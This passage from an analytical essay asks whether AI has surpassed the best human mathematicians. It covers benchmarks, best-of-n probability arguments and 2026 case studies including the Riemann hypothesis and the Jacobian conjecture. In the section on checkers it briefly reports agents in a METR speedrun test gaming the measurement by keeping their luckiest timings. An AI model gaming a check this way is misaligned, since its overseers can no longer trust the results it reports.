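A job's length also doesn't measure how hard its hardest step is. Copying the details of several thousand invoices into a spreadsheet might take 100 hours, but any careful clerk could do it, while a short proof might need an idea that most mathematicians would never have. A model can lengthen its time horizon just by losing track of what it's doing less often. That matters a lot to a company that wants to hand over a whole project, but it doesn't make the finished project better than a good employee's.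 A task that no person can do has no human working time, so METR can't place it on its scale.

### Scales without a human top

Some measures carry on past the best human. Head-to-head ratings are the most familiar. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a lead of *d* points translates into an expected share of wins:

*expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))*

On the Elo scale, a system that beats the best human in nine comparisons out of ten is rated about 380 points higher than that human. If a second system beats the first just as often, it is rated about another 380 points higher, even though no human took part in those comparisons.

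The rating can be used to compare models with people only if people's work is rated too. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-3D, in which human graders judge interactive 3D scenes built by models. GPT-6.2 Astra has 1318 points, Claude Fable 5.2 has 1271 and GPT-6.2 Sol has 1259. If these work like ordinary Elo points, graders should prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time. But we can't infer from these ratings whether a professional designer would score 900 or 1900. Blind comparisons that included designers' work would settle that. The test is also limited by the graders' ability, because when two scenes are both too good for them to criticise, their choices may depend on taste. Chess doesn't have this problem, since the rules decide who has won.

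Optimization scores don't need graders. They measure something like the running time of a program or the length of a delivery route, and the best possible score depends on the task, not on what people have achieved so far. The NanoGPT speedrun described above is one such test. If an AI halved the record time, the gain would be as easy to measure as the human improvements were. Records in mathematics, such as the largest known example of some object, work in much the same way. A new record proves only that the system has beaten what people have done so far.

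Benchmarks can also use unsolved problems, since whoever solves one has done something nobody had done before. These problems have no answer key, so Epoch AI's first approach was to choose ones whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer program to check, such as an elliptic curve with some unusual property. Even these can be hard to check reliably. In July 2026, when its *FrontierMath* open problems collection had 50 problems, Epoch AI removed two because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions, according to the collection's change log.

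Assigning credit has also been difficult. In August, Epoch AI recorded one problem as solved by humans because the people involved couldn't clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which people actively directed an AI but would probably have failed without it.

### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

A newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which uses questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or made popular, avoids both troubles. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists 1,217 such problems, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Many Erdős problems turned out to be easy once somebody looked at them. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution by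 a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark in which an AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof, so no expert has to mark the proofs. The AI works alone, without internet access but with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. Everybody can see the failures as well as the successes, which is rarely true when a company announces that its AI has solved a problem.

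In the first run a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of Astra's solutions cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. The whole run cost about $20,000, so each solution cost about $10,000 once the failures are included. Astra also solved a third problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it had cost $405. (They had metered the model at the wrong prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget.)

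They then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five in every attempt, and two others in only one attempt out of three. The 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. By 29 October 2026, somebody had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list in about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. The total of 17 isn't a score for any model, because solutions from outside the benchmark didn't have to keep to its budget.

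Nobody had solved any of this benchmark's problems when it opened, so the human score was zero. Astra's 3% was therefore higher than every mathematician's score, which would be impossible on the IMO. The four models that scored 0% did no worse than the mathematicians, and the benchmark can't show whether they are far below the best mathematicians or just short of a first solution. Lean adds to the uncertainty because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in a form that Lean accepts. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof in ordinary language was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

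A solution also doesn't show which advantage produced it. Bloom expects that most solutions to these problems would contain important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. An AI might find such a change because it has ideas that no mathematician would have, but it might equally do so because it knows the methods of many fields, or because it can try hundreds of routes for the price of a day of a mathematician's time. Astra's argument on one of the problems needs no advanced theory, and its cheapest solution cost $47, which suggests that a person could have found the argument too. Most of the 68 problems have had a great deal of attention over several decades, so mathematicians are less likely to have missed such arguments across the list as a whole than for an obscure problem.

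The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of problem, because Erdős and Bloom had chosen the problems before any model started. Mathematicians often find choosing a problem harder than solving it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

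## Whether many fast attempts add up to better work

An AI that can try hundreds of approaches to a problem for the price of one day of a mathematician's time might get further than any mathematician, even if each of its attempts is worse than theirs. Enough speed, or enough cheap copies, would then produce better work than any human's. Philosophers argued about whether this is possible long before anyone could test it, and much of the answer follows from simple probability.

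### Speeding up a dog

The sped-up dog that Vinge and Bostrom both used as an illustration is also an argument that speed alone doesn't lead to better work. A dog that thought a million times faster would have a million times as many dog thoughts, but presumably it still couldn't prove anything about prime numbers. Bostrom wrote in August 1998 that some people infer from this that there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed.

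A month later, in a mailing list reply, *Re* (1998), Bostrom raised the main objection himself. If a computer can run a superintelligence, people could in principle work through the same program by hand and, with enough time and resources, do everything it does.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, defends this view in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. Because human brains are computers of this kind, he concludes, people can think anything that an artificial mind can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can increase.

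Deutsch also has an answer to the argument about the dog. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. The ape lacks the right program, and presumably the dog does too. Running the wrong program faster doesn't change it into the right one. Deutsch therefore agrees with Bostrom about what would happen to the dog but disagrees about people, because he thinks we already have a program that can reach any explanation.

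The dog example shows that speed isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that anything is as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. People write things down, build instruments and learn from people who have died. Dogs do none of this, so we may well have crossed a threshold that they haven't.

Deutsch's argument is hard to fault if people have unlimited time, but the human ceiling is the best they can do in a stated time. Suppose an AI needs a trillion multiplications to write one word. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to produce the same word, and wouldn't understand it any better at the end. Deutsch accepts such limits. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He proposes speeding people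 up with the same technology. Patel doubted that this would be easy, and it would also remove the limit on tools that the human ceiling depends on.

Bostrom took a position between the two. He thought that people could in principle do the same things as a superintelligence, but that it might have so much more processing power that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description of it. His reason was that it would use this power to find better methods and concepts quickly. That seems right, and it means that the effect of speed depends on what a system uses it for.

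### The best of many attempts

The simplest way to turn speed into better work is *best-of-n*, which means making *n* separate attempts and keeping the one judged best. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The standard deviation measures how much their quality varies. About two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it.

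The table shows how good the best attempt will be on average, assuming the checker always picks it. The last column converts this to a scale where the average attempt gets 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99 |

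Suppose the scores of an AI's attempts at a task are normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten attempts will, on average, score about 15 points more than a single attempt. Going from a thousand attempts to a million adds only about 16 more points to the best score, and costs a thousand times as much. About one attempt in 3.5 million will score at least 100, which is five standard deviations above the average.

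Whether an AI can surpass the best human work by making many attempts therefore depends mostly on how close its ordinary work already is. The AI needs about 32,000 attempts to match the best human work once if that work would score 90 on this scale, and about a billion if it would score 110.

Real attempts may not follow a bell curve, and if brilliant ones are more common than the curve implies, extra attempts help more. But copies of one model aren't independent. They learned from the same data, so if one misreads a problem, the others probably will too. Suppose three quarters of the variance in quality (the square of the standard deviation) comes from something that all attempts at a problem share. Only the remaining quarter varies between attempts, so their standard deviation is halved, and so is the gain from repeating them. The best of a million attempts would then score 74 on average,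 slightly worse than the best of a hundred independent ones.

### The checker

The table also assumes that somebody or something can tell which attempt is best. Suppose instead that the checker's scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality, where 1 means that they agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. If both follow normal distributions, then:

*expected gain = r × expected gain with a perfect checker*

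If the correlation between the checker's scores and actual quality is *r* = 0.5, the attempt it picks from a million is about 2.4 standard deviations better than the average attempt. A perfect checker would need only about 80 attempts to do as well. With *r* = 0.3, picking from a million attempts gives a smaller gain than picking from ten with a perfect checker.

So someone with a thousand times more computing power than a rival can still lose if the rival has better judgment. The formula also overstates how well a checker works when it rewards the wrong thing, because more attempts make it more likely that one of them exploits the mistake. This happened in METR's NanoGPT test, where the agents kept their luckiest timings.

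Methods of checking work differ enormously in cost and reliability. Lean and the rules of chess are cheap to apply and almost never wrong. Nothing comparable exists for essays or business plans, and if an expert charges $50 to read each one, checking a million costs $50 million.

Deutsch thinks chess programs and thinkers differ in this respect. He argues that every improvement since Alan Turing designed the first chess program in 1948 has come from further narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. Someone looking for an explanation has no such goal, because deciding what would count as a good answer is part of the job. The contrast is useful but too sharp for mathematics, where a program can check any formal proof of a precisely stated conjecture, though no program can certify that the conjecture was worth stating.

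### When one attempt has almost no chance

Some tasks have no scale of quality, since an attempt either succeeds or fails. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three thousand have a 95% chance. If each attempt has a one in a million chance, a thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance. If each attempt has no chance, as with the dog and the proof about prime numbers, more attempts don't help.

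A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is rarely exactly zero. But if *p* is one in 10^100, nobody will ever make enough attempts to expect a success. More attempts therefore improve quality slowly, and only with a good checker. They also can't raise it far beyond what a single attempt has a realistic chance of reaching.

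### Two ways round the limit

Attempts can build on one another. Suppose a proof needs 20 ideas in a row and a model has a one in ten chance of finding each idea. Attempts at the whole proof would succeed once in 10^20 tries on average. But if a checker can confirm each idea as the model finds it, the model can keep it and look for the next. Each idea then takes ten tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 200.

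People have always done science this way, and it's the main reason a civilisation can do things no individual could do from scratch. This approach needs a checker that can recognise partial progress, which is often harder than recognising a finished proof. It also makes speed and copies less interchangeable. More copies can shorten the search for each idea, but nobody can start looking for the next idea until somebody has found the previous one, so a long chain of ideas favours a system that thinks quickly.

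Developers can also train a model on its own best attempts, so that its average attempt improves. If training raises the average by one standard deviation without changing the spread, a result that was five standard deviations above the average is now four above it, and the expected number of tries falls from 3.5 million to about 32,000. Another round of the same size reduces it to about 740. The trained model keeps this improvement on new problems, whereas best-of-n alone has to repeat its many tries on each one.

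A model trained on the attempts a bad checker approves will get better at passing the check, but its work may not improve. Training may also make the attempts more alike, which can make exceptional results much rarer even as the typical attempt improves. If the average rises by one standard deviation but the spread halves, the result that was five standard deviations above the average is now eight of the new, smaller ones above it, and would take over a thousand trillion tries.

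A better model can help more than a lot of extra time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a contest related to the one METR used. Lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042 after 6.1 days of work, while Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 after one day. The two models worked with different software, which may explain some of the gap. More time did help Fable 5, which reached 2,726 after 8.7 days. That closed about 82% of the distance to the human record, which no model matched.

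### Two thirds of the zeros

In August 2026 Claude proved a result about the Riemann zeta function, and Anthropic published unusually detailed records of the work. The function takes in a number with two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map, and returns another such number. The points where it returns zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros that affect the primes in this way lie on one vertical line, the critical line. His suggestion, known as the Riemann hypothesis, was still unproved when Claude began, and mathematicians had shown only that at least a certain share of these zeros are on the line.

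Progress in raising that share had been slow. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, traces the record from one third in 1974 to just over two fifths in 1989 and five twelfths, or about 41.6%, in 2020. Each step refined the same method. Claude raised the share to 67.2% with a different method.

According to Anthropic, the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 sub-agents, copies of the model that each worked on a separate task. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments. Sumner contributed little except messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced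 31 million tokens of output, perhaps as much text as a fast typist could type in two or three working years.

The breakthrough came from a sub-agent labelled E2, whose log fills most of Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). An earlier sub-agent had noticed that a quantity that should be positive to behave like an ordinary density was negative along part of the line. The copy of Claude in charge told E2 to use this to limit how many zeros could lie off the line. After about fifty minutes, E2 concluded that the plan would yield nothing because the number it had to calculate was always zero. An hour and a half later, it wrote an argument that reversed the plan.

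In outline, the argument is a piece of counting. Claude builds a large square table of numbers, a matrix, which it can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. A matrix of this kind has a certain number of positive and negative directions. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair contributes at most one positive direction between them. Using the primes, Claude could show that the number of positive directions is at least about three quarters of the number of zeros. If *x* is the share of zeros on the line, then:

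*x + (1 − x) ÷ 2 ≥ 3/4, so x ≥ 1/2*

E2 had been told to count negative directions but got its result by counting positive ones. The next morning, another sub-agent found an inequality that accounts for the size of each pair's contribution as well as the number of pairs. This raised the result from one half to two thirds, and some fine-tuning added the last half a percentage point.

The copy in charge wrote of the first claim, "My prior is that it's wrong", and sent the argument to three reviewers, who each looked for a different flaw without seeing the others' work. One of their tests applied the argument to functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. If the argument put too many of their zeros on the line, it had to be wrong. Another sub-agent received only the statement of a key step and proved it from scratch. After ten rounds, Claude judged that more checking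 by copies of itself would add nothing and that the argument needed a human number theorist. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined it, and Claude and another employee produced a version that Lean could check. Lean is especially valuable here because copies of one model might all miss the same mistake.

Best-of-n doesn't describe this well. If each of the 650 ideas had had a 0.46% chance of working, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all of them failed, so the true chance per idea was probably lower. Even at 0.46%, 60 more attempts would have had only a 24% chance of producing a success. This estimate is rough, because the 650 ideas were aimed at the Riemann hypothesis and the eventual result was a by-product. Still, it suggests that the second session did more than add 60 attempts with the same odds. E2 started from an earlier sub-agent's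 discovery, worked on one idea for three and a half hours, and left something for the next sub-agent to improve.

The result was better than anything mathematicians had proved about this question. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*).

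It is much less clear that no human could have done it. Hugh Montgomery had derived the same two thirds in 1973, for a closely related count, by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024, four mathematicians published a version of his main calculation that didn't need the assumption, and two of them later asked in print what would follow if it could be removed from the rest of the proof. Specialists had therefore had all the pieces for only about two years. The new step is short and uses mostly standard linear algebra. A specialist would quite possibly have found it before long, so Claude's clearest advantage here was speed.

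The method also has limits that more sub-agents couldn't have overcome. Claude calculates that no argument using the same information about the zeros can prove that the share of simple zeros, which occur only once, is above about 68.2%. The method couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis either, because some functions with zeros off the line satisfy the same conditions.

### Three curves in ten billion billion

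The search for elliptic curves of high rank comes much closer to pure best-of-n. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians want to know which fractions *x* and *y* satisfy it. They can construct new solutions from a few starting ones by drawing lines through the points on the curve. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate infinite families of solutions this way. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

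Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. Mathematicians took another 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other. They used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the field well, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* (2026). By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

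A computer can check answers to this problem almost perfectly. *Rank >= 32* (2026), a page on the number theorist Andrej Dujella's website, gives one of the record curves and 32 points on it. A computer can confirm that each point lies on the curve by putting its coordinates into the equation, and another standard calculation shows whether the points are independent. A searcher can therefore discard trillions of failures without a person looking at any of them.

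That makes enormous numbers of attempts practical. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about ten billion billion (10^19) curves, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in November 2026. They found three of rank at least 32. At that rate, a search of a billion curves would have about a one in three billion chance of finding one.

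Even those odds depend on a human idea. All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in the right way to get curves whose rank is likely to be unusually high. In the formula above, Elkies had raised *p* enough for a large number of attempts to find records. "AI is now a real participant in the search," Dujella told Quanta Magazine, but a human built the surface that makes the records possible. Since August, Li has found several more surfaces that work about as well, so the search hasn't relied entirely on Elkies' original one.

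The new records are higher than any found before AI was used in the search, and they came much faster. They don't settle whether ranks can grow without limit, and another 10^19 curves wouldn't either, because no finite list of examples can prove that. Blair Butler, one of the mathematicians who found a curve of rank at least 32, thinks that question needs "some kind of genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes had half-expected that the curves of rank 30 and 31 were meant to advertise an unpublished method that could produce a new record every week, but no such method has appeared.

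## What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics is a good place to look for AI work above the human ceiling, because other people can check a proof and because AI solved several problems in 2026 that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Five questions help to tell whether AI got ahead in each case by knowing more fields, by searching faster, or by doing something no person could do:

1. Had strong mathematicians tried hard to solve the problem?
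2. Would an expert who happened to know the missing background probably have found the answer?
3. Did the solution need a new concept, or did it join known ones?
4. What did the human collaborators supply?
5. Can people shorten or explain the solution afterwards?

Explaining a solution is usually much easier than finding it, so a yes to the last question is only weak evidence that a person could have found the solution alone.

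Famous results are also a biased sample. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing or the human help. Such results are therefore a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. A single success can still be informative about the human ceiling, because the ceiling concerns the best work.

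### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, in a diamond made of two equilateral triangles. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how quickly this maximum grows as the number of points increases.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid, the point eight steps across and one up is as far away as the point seven across and four up, because 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² are both 65. A point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid can make that distance one unit. With a well-chosen distance, a grid of *n* points has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs of points one unit apart, where *c* is a fixed number. He conjectured that no arrangement does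 essentially better. A Lean version of the disproof, listed in Reservoir (2026), a catalogue of Lean software, shows that some arrangements beat this formula however large *c* is.

Strong mathematicians had worked on the problem, but most were trying to prove Erdős right. The model's counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which studies enlarged versions of the whole numbers. The grid's coincidences come from the simplest of these, the whole numbers with the square root of −1 added, while the counterexample uses much larger ones.

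Bruce Schneier and a co-author discuss this result in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026). They think that an algebraic number theorist who deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that such a person had no reason to work on points in a plane. That seems right, though the number theorist would also have had to spend time on the chance that an 80-year consensus was wrong. A mathematician can lose a year on a failed attempt, while an AI company loses only some computing time.

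People easily understood the argument. On 11 June, AI systems from three companies, directed from a single session, translated it into Lean in one working day. The advantage was mostly breadth, helped by AI's ability to try unpopular ideas cheaply.

### Three points that land in one place

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points in space using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. That would mean no two points land in the same place.

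Ott-Heinrich Keller set the conjecture out in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. According to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*, academics had spent decades trying to prove it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, posted a counterexample that takes up 216 characters. His map sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these three coordinates:

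*(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*

*y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*

*2x − 3x²y − x³z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean.

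Claude can't have found this map by blind trial and error. The three formulas have degrees seven, six and four, so together they can have up to 239 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^114 maps to try. But the map has a symmetry. If you double *x*, halve *y* and divide *z* by four, each of the three new coordinates is just multiplied by a fixed factor. Only 20 of the 239 coefficients can be nonzero in a map with that symmetry, which makes the search far smaller. We can't tell from the formulas whether Claude used this symmetry, but it must have narrowed the search somehow. Schneier and his co-author similarly think it combined a learned intuition with a lot of computing.

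The human contribution looks small, though few details are on record. In a post reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. An explanation also followed quickly, with Tao publishing a "digestion" of the counterexample on 21 July, according to the bibliography of *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026).

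Unlike with the unit distance problem, specialists weren't obviously missing any background knowledge here. They knew the relevant algebra and had computers that could multiply polynomials, but they lacked a good guess about where to look, and perhaps the belief that there was anything to find. The AI's advantage was search guided by good guesses. A person who had guessed the symmetry could probably have finished the job with ordinary software, so I'd put the result below the human ceiling, but with less confidence than for unit distance.

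### The recombination argument

In an essay in Schneier on Security, Schneier and his co-author argue that AI's mathematical successes had been either counterexamples to statements that people were trying to prove or applications of known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. They say both kinds take creativity, which they compare to what made AI good at Go. But none of the results had required an extensive new theory, and the essay calls them relatively low-hanging fruit.

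They took building a theory to mean something like working out which objects matter to a question and then developing a body of knowledge about them. They judged AI very strong at searching and recombining but weak at building theories, and guessed that this weakness would disappear "sooner rather than later".

This description of the summer of 2026 is fairly accurate, although Claude's August result about the zeros of the zeta function, which James Maynard credited with a real new idea, fits it less well. The description also suggests that AI won't be able to solve problems that need new theory until it can build some. Two later results test that prediction.

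### A margin along the edge

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes all lie in a vertical strip one unit wide, and the hypothesis is that a margin of some fixed width along each edge of the strip contains none of them. Mathematicians had long known that no zeros lie on the edges themselves, but they couldn't rule out zeros that get closer and closer to the edges farther up the strip.

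Such a margin limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100, and the usual formula predicts that number with some error. If the margin were a tenth of a unit wide (an illustrative figure), the error would be at most about 10^90. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10^50. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

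This problem had received plenty of attention. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered, and they and other number theorists have since worked through it.

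Missing background is a weaker explanation here than it was for unit distance, where the people who had the technique weren't looking at the problem. In this case, some of the techniques came from specialists in the subject, who knew how important a proof would be but still didn't see how to combine the techniques.

The result supports part of the recombination argument but weakens the rest. OpenAI's model did recombine known ideas, but recombination went much further than experts had thought it could. Nor was the result an easy one. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant in AI mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". If experts can't tell beforehand which problems need new theory, we can't use the claim that AI can't build theories to predict which problems it will fail to solve.

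I would still call this breadth, since the ideas were known and people could follow the proof. Nobody knows whether a large team would have found it in ten years, but my guess is that it probably would have, because some of the key techniques were in active use.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which says that every zero of the zeta function that affects the primes lies exactly on the critical line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and no problem in the subject was more famous. Alpöge and Claude also proved the same statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, related functions that describe patterns such as how many primes end in 7.

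The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 about a simpler, analogous problem. Stepanov used polynomials that are zero at a point several times over, as (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times at *x* = 2. His argument relied on this repetition, called multiplicity, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

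Claude also worked out how long the chain should be. In a much simplified form, suppose *E* is the error in predicting the primes up to *X*, and *m* is the number of lifts. Each lift strengthens the bound, but the cost of controlling the chain grows with the square of its length:

*m × E ≤ X + m², so E ≤ X/m + m*

Lengthening the chain shrinks the first term but increases the second. The best choice is *m* = √*X*, which gives an error of at most 2√*X*, about the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. The real proof has to establish every part of this inequality for the far more complicated objects that the letters stand for.

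#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says that he brought himself and Claude to the point of combining two very different ideas from a simpler setting, then guided the work to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published one of the starting ideas, to 16 November.

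In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, argues that current AI could not have done this alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process throughout. There is some evidence for this. When a colleague with no mathematical training asked Claude to attack the same problem in August, all 650 of its ideas failed. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI's October results didn't exist yet and the model may have improved in between, but expert direction is the most obvious difference between the two attempts.

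Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude did more than quickly fill in his details. It supplied a central idea and most of the specialist knowledge, and Maier reports that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. The result shows that the pair could do something neither had managed separately, but it doesn't show that Claude can pick the right direction.

Other people contributed indirectly. Marcus points out that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that volunteers built over several years. Tao makes the related point that the models are trained on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries.

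#### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released only the proof in Lean, without a paper. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. If Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, is sound, nobody has to read the lines to know that the conclusion follows.

Kernels and the software around them can have bugs, so independent checkers matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug from September that let its discoverers get Lean to accept a very short "proof" of the theorem, whose real proof is enormous. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and that nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Other mathematicians ran further checkers on the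 proof, which is correct, and read the formal definitions by hand to make sure that the statement proved was the real Riemann hypothesis and not an easier one under the same name.

#### How long the proof really is

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written proof as about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary. The widely quoted figure of 250,000 pages is wrong. It came from Alpöge's announcement, and he later said it was a joke.

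The 17 million lines of Lean are an equally misleading measure of difficulty. Earlier in the year, Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s in papers of about 130 pages that build on a large body of earlier theory. So a theorem that people can prove and explain took about three quarters as many lines as the Riemann hypothesis.

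On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed six checkers.

People can shorten a proof without understanding it, especially when an AI helps. Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers with the help of three companies' AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and reduced the heart of the proof to thirteen statements, none of which it proved outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying of the theorem that "we don't even know why" it is true. For now, the answer to the fifth question is that people can shorten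 the proof with AI's help but can't yet explain it.

That could change quickly, and it matters for the comparison with people because whether a theorem is within human reach depends on its easiest proof. The first proof found is often much harder than the easiest one. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap, that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. If somebody finds a 200-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis next year, proving it will look much less superhuman.

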